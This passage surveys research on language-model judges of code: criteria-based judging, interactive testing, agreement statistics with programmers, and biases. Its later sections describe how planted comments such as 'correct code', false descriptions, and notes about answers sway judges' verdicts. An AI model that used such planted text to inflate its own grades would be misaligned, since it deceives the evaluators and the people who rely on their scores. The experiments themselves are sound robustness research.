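CODAL-Bench uses the same few criteria for every task with a given tag. A newer approach has the judge write criteria for each task and compare two answers on each of them. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested it on BigCodeReward, a collection of coding tasks in which people chose between two answers or called a tie. Their method has five steps:

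1. The judge model writes criteria for the task, having seen both answers.
2. For each criterion, it decides which answer is better, whether they tie, or whether there is too little evidence.
3. It splits tied criteria into finer ones and judges those.
4. It repeats the comparisons with the answers in the opposite order, and the program discards any verdict that changes.
5. It weighs the remaining verdicts and makes an overall choice.

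The judge also receives written guidance on what people care about. To produce it, Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the judge's choices and reasons with people's votes and look for qualities the judge tended to neglect or overrate. They tested the method on the other 3,785 examples, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge.

| Set-up | Share of human choices predicted |
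|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Criteria, with each answer scored separately (best version) | 55.0% |
| Criteria, with the answers compared directly | 61.8% |
| One overall comparison, with guidance | 64.4% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

Always choosing the first answer would score 45%, so even the full method is far from perfect. Adding criteria made the judge worse when it scored each answer separately, and only slightly better when it compared answers directly. Guidance alone raised the plain judge's score by 4.0 points, about two thirds of the full 5.9-point gain. Telling the judge what people want seems to matter more than the elaborate procedure, which also needs many more calls to the model. The guidance also raised the plain judge's score from 65.0% to 67.7% on a separate set of web-development comparisons.

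The criteria make a verdict easier to check, as one of Li and colleagues' examples shows. The task was to write a C++ program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row switches on or off depending on its own state and its two neighbours'. The plain judge chose the simpler program. The judge using the full method chose the other, citing its coloured output and its handling of cells at the edges. One criterion was whether a user could change the pattern's size while the program was running. Neither program allowed this, but the judge still awarded the point to the program it preferred.

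The more important difference between the two programs is that the simpler one, as printed, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong. It would draw a single mark moving diagonally down the screen instead of a spreading triangle. This error appears neither in the plain judge's reasons nor among the advantages that Li and colleagues list for the other program. The full method led to a sensible choice but apparently missed the best reason for it. Anyone who knew the pattern would have seen the error by running the program.

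### Using the program before judging it

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues had an agent try out a finished web application before the judge compared it with another. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this for up to 30 steps. The judge then receives the code, a screenshot and a recording of the session. Games pause between actions so that a slow model doesn't lose while deciding which key to press.

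Chi and colleagues collected 6,858 pairs of websites that users had requested, tried and voted on. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched the users' choices 65.6% of the time when given only the code, 67.6% when also given a screenshot, and 69.1% when a recording was added as well. Guessing would give 50%, because the collection excludes ties. The gain from the recording is useful but small. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant gain from either addition, and the researchers suspect that it is tuned for code and makes poor use of images.

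Across all the judges and reward models, the recordings helped most with simulations and games, where much of the quality depends on how things move. Recordings generally worked best when the agent reacted to each new screen, although even random clicking gave some improvement.

Letting the judge play a game helped it find unmet requirements more than it helped it recognize met ones. Chi and colleagues took 412 requirements from users' conversations about games they were building, such as that a player must be able to stand on a platform. People confirmed that the games failed 323 of these requirements and met 89. GPT 5.6 Sol identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements from the code alone and 71.1% when it could play the game. It identified 91.0% of the met requirements from the code alone and 92.1% when it could play.

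The published overall accuracies, 77.0% and 81.6%, weight these two groups equally. Weighting by the number of requirements would lower them to about 69% and 76%, so the choice of average again affects how large the improvement looks. Both methods still did poorly when they had to identify what might be broken without being told.

Better fault-finding also led to better repairs. GPT 5.6 Luna tried to fix the broken games and checked its own work. It repaired 75.5% of the faults within five attempts when it could play the game, and 55.4% when it could only read the code. The stronger Sol model decided which repairs had succeeded, and the advantage of playing the game remained when Sol judged from the code alone.

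The main obstacle is cost, since the agent calls a model at nearly every step. Interaction also suits only some preferences. The people who voted on these websites judged what they saw on the screen, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the code is readable or follows a sensible style. A ternary search with no interface has nothing to click, and a judge still has to read its comments to grade them.

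## Whether judge models agree with programmers

Weyssow and colleagues compared their judge models' ratings with human ratings on 100 responses, 20 for each preference. Two of the researchers rated each response from 1 to 10, following the same procedure as the judges. Ratings up to two points apart counted as agreement. On one readability task, for example, GPT-4 and one researcher gave a 10 and the other researcher gave an 8, so all three counted as agreeing.

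The results are reported as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each mark.

| Preference | GPT-3.5 with each person | GPT-4 with each person | The two people with each other |
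|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.29 and 0.32 | 0.39 and 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Explanation | 0.78 and 0.67 | 0.49 and 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Complexity and efficiency | 0.50 and 0.58 | 0.49 and 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Readability | 0.83 and 0.91 | 0.48 and 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.77 and 0.67 | 0.48 and 0.37 | 0.60 |

On readability and style, GPT-3.5 agreed with the people clearly more than GPT-4 did. It also agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other on explanation, readability and style, but clearly less on instruction following. Weyssow and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may therefore be a reliable substitute for human judgment on most of the preferences.

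That doesn't quite follow, because a judge can achieve this just by giving scores between the two people's scores. If one person gives a response 6 and the other gives it 10, they disagree, but a judge that gives it 8 agrees with both.

### What a tolerance of two points does

Suppose two raters spread their marks evenly from 1 to 10. By chance, they would give the same mark 10% of the time and marks within two points of each other 44% of the time. If they are within two points on 16 of 20 responses, kappa is (0.80 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.64.

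This is the two researchers' kappa for readability. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 agreed with one researcher on about 18 of the 20 responses and with the other on about 19, while GPT-4 agreed with them on about 14. GPT-3.5 therefore agreed with each researcher on two or three more responses than the researchers agreed on with each other. The 95% margin of error on a kappa of 0.64 would be about ±0.31.

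The figures are even less certain if the marks are bunched. Two raters who use only marks from 7 to 10, each equally often, will be within two points of each other 87.5% of the time by chance. Agreement on 19 of 20 responses then gives a kappa of 0.60, and agreement on 18 gives 0.20. Some bunching is likely, since the researchers tended to give higher marks than either judge. GPT-4 spread its marks more evenly, which Weyssow and colleagues give as one reason for its lower kappas.

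A tolerance also hides consistent differences, because a judge that always scored two points below a person would be counted as agreeing on every response. The average scores that GPT-3.5 gave to models before retraining ranged from 6.00 to 8.28, a range only slightly wider than the tolerance. A judge that was two points harsher on one model than on another could therefore reverse most of the rankings on CODAL-Bench and still pass this check.

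### One model's responses

The check could not have detected unfairness of that kind, because all 100 responses came from one model, a version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct that Weyssow and colleagues had trained on GPT-3.5's ratings. Its responses probably had many of the features that GPT-3.5 rates highly, such as plentiful comments. The check therefore provides little evidence about how GPT-3.5's judgments would compare with a programmer's on code without comments, like the ternary-search function discussed earlier.

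The raters were also researchers applying their own project's criteria, so their agreement with a judge shows that the judge applies those criteria much as they do. Other programmers might not choose the same criteria or want "comprehensive" comments in their own code.

A judge that agrees with people may still miss bugs. GPT-3.5, for example, gave similar ratings to working and failing programs. People may also miss bugs when they read a program to rate its readability.

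Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) repeated this check in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*. They compared three judges with a human annotator on 200 CODAL-Bench problems, 40 for each preference. All three judges date from 2024 or earlier.

| Judge | Kappa, ratings within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
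| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5 again came first, so its lead in the original check is less likely to have been luck. But its kappa with a tolerance of 2 was lower than the 0.63 it averaged in the original, and its lead almost disappeared with a tolerance of 3. That tolerance is loose, since two marks chosen at random from 1 to 10 are within three points of each other 58% of the time.

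The two sets of kappas aren't strictly comparable because Sivapiran and Uddin used a weighted version, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close. They also appear to have had only one annotator, so there is no measure of agreement between programmers to compare the judges with. A kappa of 0.55 might be poor if two programmers would reach 0.80 with each other, but about as good as possible if they would reach only 0.55.

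Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5 as the judge for their training experiments because of this result. They acknowledge that they based the five preferences on accepted engineering practice rather than asking developers what they want.

### Predicting what developers choose

Other researchers have tested judges on choices that developers made for their own purposes. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, introduced a method called TRACE and applied it to three kinds of work, with about 500 pairs of answers for each:

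- In code completion, a developer was writing a file and chose which of two suggestions to insert.
- In code editing, a developer selected some code, described a change, and chose between two edited versions.
- In chat, a user asked for code and chose between two replies.

They tested 13 judges, including general models, models trained specifically for judging, and two reward models. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were from 2025. Each language model judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The table shows how often the best judge matched the developer's choice.

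| Work | Best judge, counting only verdicts that survived swapping | Best judge, counting all pairs | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Editing | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

The headline result, that the best judges are only 6 to 18 points above chance, comes from the first column, which makes some judges look better than they are. Atla Selene 1, the 70-billion-parameter model with the highest chat score in that column, was right on only 24.4% of all pairs, which implies that it gave a usable verdict on little more than a third of them. GPT-5 mini was almost as accurate when its verdicts were consistent, at 65.6%, and it was consistent on nearly 90% of pairs.

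The last column shows how often the annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's, based on 30 examples of each kind of work. Even people often failed to predict the developer's choice, especially for edits, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

With only 30 examples, the margin of error on these human figures is 13 to 17 points. People probably predict completions better than the judges do. In chat, though, the best judges' consistent verdicts were about as accurate as the annotators' choices, so this comparison doesn't show that the judges were worse. A fair test would compare people and judges on the same several hundred examples.

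From the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer chose the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the other. This is a sensible way to find real comparisons, but it also excludes cases in which the developer read both suggestions and preferred the first.

### What judges and developers value

To find out why judges and developers disagree, Mittal and colleagues estimated how much weight each gives to different qualities. TRACE does this in four steps:

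1. GPT-4o describes how the two answers differ in a sample of pairs, and three engineers explain their own choices on 30 examples of each kind of work.
2. A language model merges these descriptions into ten criteria for completion, ten for editing and ten for chat.
3. GPT-5.1 decides which answer in each pair better meets each criterion, or whether they tie.
4. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each criterion predicts the developers' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge.

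A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the criteria into the odds of choosing an answer. Let s1 be 1 if the second answer is better on the first criterion, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they tie, and so on up to s10. Leaving out any constant term, the model is:

```
log(odds of choosing the second answer) = b1*s1 + b2*s2 + ... + b10*s10
```

The weights b1 to b10 are estimated from the choices. If a judge's weight for a criterion is higher than the developers' weight, that criterion affects the judge's choices more than the developers'.

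In chat, the judges put more weight than developers did on how well an answer explained its code. GPT-5's weight for this criterion was 0.355 higher, so a better explanation multiplied the odds of GPT-5 choosing an answer by 1.43 times as much as it did for a developer. The judges tended to prefer longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. The judges also gave too little weight to solutions that used detailed knowledge of the user's problem.

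On completion tasks, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour and too little to whether the code was explicit and clear. For example, one function counts, for each day, how many days in a row up to then a share price has been no higher than that day's price. The developer chose a version that set the first day's answer separately, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred one that handled every day in the same loop.

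The result for chat is relevant to CODAL-Bench's explanation category, which rewards thoroughness. A judge could apply that category's criteria perfectly and still favour answers that many developers would find too long. The developers in TRACE were choosing code to use, so they may have needed less explanation than the broad audience CODAL-Bench is meant for.

Some of the individual differences are probably due to chance. Mittal and colleagues list 35 cases in which a judge's weight differed significantly from the developers', but they made 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria). At a 95% confidence level, about 20 of them would appear significant even if there were no real differences. The test also treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimates from the same few hundred choices.

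Patterns that recur across judges are more convincing. Four judges gave significantly too much weight to explanations in chat, and five gave too little weight to clarity in completion. No judge erred in the opposite direction in either case. The results for clarity in editing are less uniform, since two judges gave it significantly less weight than the developers did and one gave it significantly more.

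The method also depends on how GPT-5.1 scores the code. Its scores were consistent when repeated, with a correlation of 0.91. But if it consistently rates explanations as clear because they are long, the regressions will reflect that error.

### Preferences in words and in code

A judge model's stated preferences can also differ from the choices it makes. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into small functions and classes), computational complexity or readability.

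In their first experiment, they asked a model to choose between two short descriptions, such as "use minimal commenting" and "use extensive commenting". In a separate session, they asked it to choose between two programs that matched those descriptions. They then repeated the experiment with the options in the opposite order.

| Model | Same preference in words and code | Same choice after swapping the order |
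|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B looks consistent only because of the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" will match its own description every time, whatever the programs contain. GPT-5 mini scored 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its choices in code usually contradicted its choices in words.

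These contradictions are a problem for anyone who picks a judge by asking about its standards, or who relies on its stated reasons. But they are not always mistakes, since a programmer might favour extensive commenting in general and still dislike a program with a comment on every obvious line. CodeGemma-7B, a small model, created the second version in each commenting and modularity pair by rewriting an existing program, so some of its comments may well have stated the obvious.

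There is also no human result for comparison. The experts had to pass a test in which they identified which program had more comments, was more modular or was more complex, but nobody asked them to choose first in words and then in code.

### How much the experts disagreed

In the second experiment, 73 experts rated the pairs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Three experts rated each pair. Five models then did the same task.

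Mokhova and colleagues report an average difference of 1.74 points between two experts. For the models, they report the difference from the experts' mean, which ranges from 1.25 points (Qwen3-Coder-30B) to 1.89 (DeepSeek-GRM-16B). Because these are different measures, Qwen3-Coder's lower figure doesn't show that it agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other.

Suppose three experts rate a pair 0, 1 and 5. The differences between their ratings are 1, 4 and 5, so their average disagreement is 3.3. A model that copied the first expert would be 2 points from the experts' mean of 2, so it would appear to agree with the group better than that expert does. A model that answered 2 would have zero disagreement, although none of the experts gave that answer.

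As a rough guide, if the ratings followed a normal distribution, a model that behaved just like a fourth expert would score about 1.42. By that standard, Qwen3-Coder still does well, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.49) is close to an ordinary expert, and GPT-5 mini (1.85) is worse. Ratings on a six-point scale aren't normally distributed, so it would be better to compare each expert with the mean of the other two and do the same for the models.

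Similar overall distributions of ratings can hide disagreement about individual pairs. GPT-5 mini gave each rating about as often as the experts did, except on commenting, but its rating for a given pair often differed from theirs.

The experts' marks for commenting differed by 1.93 points on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if they had picked marks from 0 to 5 at random. There was hardly any shared view of commenting for a judge to match, though individual experts may have had firm views. They agreed more on readability, where the average difference was 1.49.

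Mokhova and colleagues also examined 20 disagreements between GPT-5 mini and the experts about computational complexity. In one, the model strongly preferred bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, to merge sort, which sorts two halves of a list and combines them. Merge sort is normally far faster on long lists. The model's stated reason was that this version of merge sort wasted time copying lists, and the researchers cite its answer as an example of brittle reasoning. The objection has some basis, but bubble sort is also slow. Two of the three experts also leaned towards bubble sort, so the problem in this case isn't that the model disagreed with them.

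### A judge that did agree

The results for *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of code completion, are much more favourable. Its 1,800 tasks are based on patterns in more than a billion interactions with completion tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each completion up to five points for relevance to the surrounding code and up to five for helpfulness.

To check the judge, three annotators independently scored 450 completions. The sample covered six programming languages and a range of models and scores. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' averages, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 50 completions (11%).

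This is good evidence that a judge can reproduce people's impressions of a completion, but not that the completion works. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average score from the judge, 9.22 out of 10, but passed the hidden tests only 32.1% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 43.5% of the time but averaged 6.11. Kumarappan and colleagues explain that the judge gives high scores to completions that are plausible in context, even if they fail. The annotators scored the same two qualities as the judge, so they may well have scored the same failing code highly.

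### Why the results differ so much

The results differ partly because of how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose people and a judge both rate with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between their ratings will be 0.80. If the answers are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation will be only 0.20, even though the judge is just as accurate.

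If ratings are roughly normally distributed, the correlation of 0.81 in *DevBench* means that the judge would rank two randomly chosen completions the same way as the annotators about 81% of the time. That is far above the 68% that the best judge achieved on completions in TRACE. But many random pairs from *DevBench* would differ obviously in quality, because its sample deliberately included completions with high and low scores. In TRACE, a developer chose between two answers to the same request, and the two suggestions in a typical completion pair differed by only about five lines.

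Agreement also depends on what the programmer is asked. Someone asked whether a completion is relevant can mostly answer from the code on the screen. A developer choosing a completion for their own file also knows what they plan to write next and what their colleagues will accept. The judge model lacks this information, which causes some of its errors.

Averaging several people's ratings also makes a judge look better, because individual tastes partly cancel out. In *DevBench*, the judge's correlation with the averaged ratings was 0.81. Based on the annotators' reported reliability, its correlation with a single annotator would be about 0.74. The difference is small because the annotators mostly agreed, and averaging has a larger effect where tastes vary more. TRACE had only one developer's choice for each pair, so every unusual preference counted as an error by the judge.

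Removing disagreements has a similar effect. CodePrefBench kept only the pairs on which its three developers didn't conflict, and the best model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 matched 72% of those choices, a higher figure than any in TRACE, which used newer judges. But averaging didn't produce strong agreement in the study by Mokhova and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge on this measure, had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the experts, apparently because the pairs were mostly matters of taste.

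Finally, how well a judge appears to agree with people depends on the measure. A judge that always scored two points lower than people would get a perfect correlation, and a perfect kappa with a tolerance of 2, but a very poor kappa with no tolerance. The percentage of correct choices gives near ties and obvious differences equal weight.

The favourable CODAL-Bench result is most relevant to comparisons between models of very different ability, because a judge that can separate good answers from bad ones will probably rank those models correctly. Comparisons between two strong models are more like TRACE, because both answers will usually be acceptable and the choice will depend on details that judges and developers disagree about. People choosing between current models most need comparisons of this second kind.

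### When people are the right standard

All these checks use people's judgments as the standard. CodePrefBench can be used to test that assumption because its labels for correctness, efficiency and security come from tests and tools. Liu and colleagues had three developers judge each pair and used the majority's answer. They gave the developers half a point when there was no clear choice. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the published scores.

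| Quality | Developers' score | Pairs without a clear choice | Correct when they chose | Best model from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% | 99.5% |

The developers were much better than the models at finding the correct program. They could run the code by hand, while the models could only read it. The best model was somewhat better than the developers at judging efficiency.

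The low security score seems to reflect the developers overlooking most of the vulnerabilities rather than preferring vulnerable code. They considered the two programs equally secure in 74% of pairs, and when they did choose, they were usually right. But the security labels have weaknesses, so some of the ties may have been reasonable, and the models may have scored well partly by recognising GPT-4o's repairs.

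The developers' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. They reported high or very high confidence in all their judgments, including those about security. A judge trained to agree with them would learn to label most of these pairs as ties.

Human judgments are also slow and expensive to collect. The three developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes each on a task, or 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues estimated that this cost $6.10 per task at California's minimum wage, about a hundred times as much as the strongest open model they tested. Checking all 500 CODAL-Bench responses from one model at that speed would take three people about 65 hours each, which helps explain why researchers check judges on such small samples.

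When tests or tools can settle a question, they are a better standard for evaluating a judge model than programmers' opinions. For security questions, a specialist's working attack is a better standard than the majority opinion of general programmers.

On matters of taste, a judge model should be compared with the programmers who will use the code. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who said that their choices about comments, modularity and the other qualities depend on the project. The average preference of programmers from elsewhere may therefore not match that of any team using the code. A team choosing a judge could have two or more of its programmers compare a few hundred pairs of answers from its own projects, then measure their agreement with each other and with the judge in the same way.

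Readability falls between the two, because programmers' ratings of it are partly taste and partly a prediction about how easily someone will understand the code. Researchers could test the prediction by giving each programmer one of two versions of the code, asking them to find a fault or make a change, and recording how long they take and whether they succeed. This would cost even more than collecting ratings, but it could show whether the long comments that judges rate highly help people work with the code.

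## What sways a judge model besides the quality of the code

Comparing a judge model with programmers can show that they disagree, but rarely why. To find a cause, researchers run controlled experiments in which they take a program the judge has already assessed, change one feature that shouldn't matter without changing what the program does, and ask the judge again. If the verdicts change more than they would if the judge reassessed the original program, the feature has influenced the judge.

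### Six changes that don't affect what a program does

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran an experiment of this kind on judgments of correctness. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) they took 200 programming-contest problems, each with one human solution that worked and one that gave wrong answers. They removed all comments. The judge saw the task and one program, reasoned about it, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". It had no tests and no reference answer. The researchers then made six changes, one at a time:

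- add the comment "correct code"
- add a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- add a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- add two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- replace every variable name with 24 random letters
- add a function that the program never uses

The table shows how often two of the six judges rated the Python programs as correct. A perfect judge would rate 100% of the working programs and 0% of the faulty ones as correct. A judge unaffected by the changes would have the same figures in every row.

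| Change | GPT-4o, working | GPT-4o, faulty | Llama-3.1-70B, working | Llama-3.1-70B, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 49% | 17% |
| "Correct code" | 92% | 49% | 83% | 42% |
| Expert author | 85% | 39% | 46% | 17% |
| Beginner author | 80% | 29% | 50% | 15% |
| False description | 61% | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Random names | 87% | 45% | 50% | 18% |
| Unused function | 78% | 33% | 44% | 17% |

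The comment "correct code" made both judges more willing to accept any program, whether or not it worked. Accepting more working programs raises accuracy and accepting more broken ones lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel and most of the change doesn't show in overall accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on these programs fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Llama's rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, because without the comment it had rejected half of the working programs.

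Claims about an expert author swayed the judge much less than the comment "correct code", even though they also promised correctness (one read "guarantees a correct solution"). The shorter comment may work better because the judge has to end its answer with the word "correct" or "incorrect", and the comment gives the verdict in that wording. Moon and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but comparing "correct code" with a comment such as "this works" would test it.

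False descriptions had the opposite effect, making judges reject more programs. They changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average across judges and languages, compared with about 16 for "correct code". In one example, the judge cited the false description as a reason for rejecting a working program. The judge could have checked the description against the code, although a description of some other task is not wholly irrelevant, since it might mean that someone wrote the program for a different purpose.

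Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, partly because false descriptions changed Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 19.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter version's by only 11.7. This comparison makes the smaller model look more robust than it is. The smaller model called just 12% of the working Python programs correct before any change, so its score had little room to fall.

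The researchers also tried random names of different lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. With single letters, it accepted slightly fewer programs than with the names that human programmers chose. With two or more letters, it accepted more, and the effect grew with length. With 24 letters, it accepted 48% of the faulty programs, up from 37%.

Each figure in the table is based on 200 programs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The large effects are more reliable because they appear in all five languages. The judges date from early 2025 or before. The version published in 2026 adds two older CodeLlama models, which were also vulnerable.

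### Position bias

In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers can also sway the judge. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer without reading either. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. If it comes first in 80% of the pairs, the judge scores 80% and looks competent. This could easily happen if a dataset lists the preferred answer first and nobody shuffles the answers. Such a judge is plausible, since Qwen3-8B changed its choice every time researchers swapped the options in the study of stated and actual preferences described earlier.

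The table compares this judge with three other invented ones. The last two columns give the results when each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order.

| Judge | Score, better answer first in 80% | Score, better answer first in 50% | Right in both orders | Same position both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 80% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
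| Recognises the better answer in 40% of pairs, otherwise picks the first | 88% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Right about 70% of pairs, whatever the order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Balancing the order removes the inflation, so the first judge's score falls from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. But balancing doesn't make a judge better at comparing code, and it doesn't distinguish the third judge from the fourth. Both score 70% on a balanced set, although the third can't tell which option is better in most pairs.

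Judging each pair in both orders does tell them apart. It also matters to anyone who acts on individual verdicts, for instance to decide which of two programs to keep. A balanced set makes the average fair, but each of the third judge's verdicts may still depend on which program came first.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) measured the effect of answer order on 5,352 pairs of answers, in which tests had shown one answer to be right and the other wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and accuracy differed by up to 14% depending on whether the right answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three types of task (writing code, repairing it and writing tests). Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the right answer first when judging new code, but with it second when judging repairs, so a correction based on a judge's bias on one task may not work on another.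 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was affected least.

Position bias can hurt a judge's results more when it has to make several comparisons in a row. In a further test, a judge passed only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at the same problem. AceReason-Nemotron-14B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B on single pairs but did worse on this test. With programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it passed 30% of the cases, while Qwen3-14B passed 37%. The researchers think its position bias is the likely cause.

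These results come from contest problems and may not carry over to style or readability. A careful judge can find the fault in a wrong program whichever program it sees first. When two programs differ only in matters of taste, there may be no clear reason to prefer one, so order could have more influence. The swapped choices in the study of stated preferences suggest this. However, differences in commenting are easier to see than a subtle bug, which could reduce the influence of order.

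Work on other kinds of text shows how much presentation order can sway a judge when quality is a matter of degree. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

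CODAL-Bench largely avoids the problem because its judge grades one response at a time beside a fixed reference. The layout may affect the grade, but it is the same for every model. Comments, names and claims inside the response can still affect the grade.

### Notes about the answers

Judges also react to descriptions of the answers in the prompt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on the CodeJudgeBench pairs with three judges: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model whose version they don't specify. They left both answers unchanged and added short notes about them. One pair of notes described the first answer as one that "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative. The first answer was correct in half of the trials, so the notes did not indicate which answer was correct.

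The table covers the code-writing task. Its figures are calculated from the published accuracies for each order.

| What the note says of the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first | Its accuracy over both orders | Qwen3-4B chose the first | Its accuracy over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 53% | 46% | 71% |
| Confident tone | 92% | 51% | 55% | 72% |
| Refined revision | 85% | 52% | 56% | 71% |
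| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 51% | 50% | 72% |
| From a well-known model | 64% | 52% | 47% | 73% |
| From the judge's own model family | 59% | 55% | 47% | 71% |
| Long and highly detailed | 29% | 51% | 39% | 69% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was barely better than guessing without the note about tone, and adding the note decided almost all of its verdicts. Its accuracy over both orders hardly changed, but on a set with the right answer first in 80% of pairs, the note would have raised its score from 58% to 76%. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and the note affected it less, though its figures are less precise because it gave a usable verdict on only 49% of these inputs. On many of the others, it kept writing until it reached the length limit or started solving the problem itself.

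It is somewhat reasonable for a judge to rely on such notes. Most programmers would lean towards a program if a trustworthy colleague said it was a corrected revision of the other, especially if they couldn't tell the two apart themselves. Whoever writes the prompt can keep such notes from influencing the judge by leaving out names, sources and descriptions it doesn't need.

The GPT judge was much more accurate, at 80% on code-writing without notes, but the researchers tested it only with the right answer first, to save money. Its accuracy rose to 89% with a note describing that answer as a refined revision and fell to 70% with a note describing it as long and detailed. On judging unit tests, a note that the right answer came from a well-known model lowered accuracy from 77% to 63%. Because the right answer always came first, the rises in accuracy show only that the note pulled the judge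 towards the first answer.

Zhao and colleagues also ran each judge twice on the same input. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on 59% of the code-writing pairs without notes and on 86% with the note about tone. A judge can therefore become more repeatable because its verdicts no longer depend on the code, and someone who checks only repeatability would mistake this for an improvement.

### When the comments are part of what is judged

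All of these experiments concern correctness, where it is clear which features are irrelevant. This is harder to decide for coding preferences, because it depends on the preference. Renaming the variables in the ternary-search function to strings of random letters leaves it just as correct and fast, so the change should not affect a judge's verdict on those qualities, but it should affect the verdict on readability. The table shows how the verdict on that function should change.

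| Change | Correctness | Efficiency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variable names | Same | Same | Worse |
| Comments that explain each stage | Same | Same | Better for most readers |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | Same | Same | Worse |
| A function that is never used | Same | Practically the same | Worse |
| The comment "correct code" | Same | Same | Same, or slightly worse |
| A note that an expert wrote it | Same | Same | Same |
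| Swapping the order of two answers | Same | Same | Same |

The changes in all seven rows can be used to test for bias in judging correctness, but only those in the last three can be used this way for readability. The other four need a test that checks whether the verdict moves in the right direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged programs with long random names correct more often, so it may also rate them as more readable, but Moon and colleagues didn't ask it to rate readability.

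The same difficulty limits the simplest remedy, which is to delete the comments, as CodePrefBench does for its three checkable qualities. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of deleting comments on two preference models they had trained, one based on Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and one on Mistral-7B. The figures below are the percentages of pairs each model judged correctly, and "all three" is the average over correctness, efficiency and security.

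| Comments in training data | Comments in the test | Nemo, correctness | Nemo, all three | Mistral-7B, correctness | Mistral-7B, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0 | 75.7 | 59.5 | 73.5 |
| No | Yes | 59.1 | 74.8 | 53.3 | 70.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| Yes | No | 55.8 | 69.1 | 63.2 | 67.9 |

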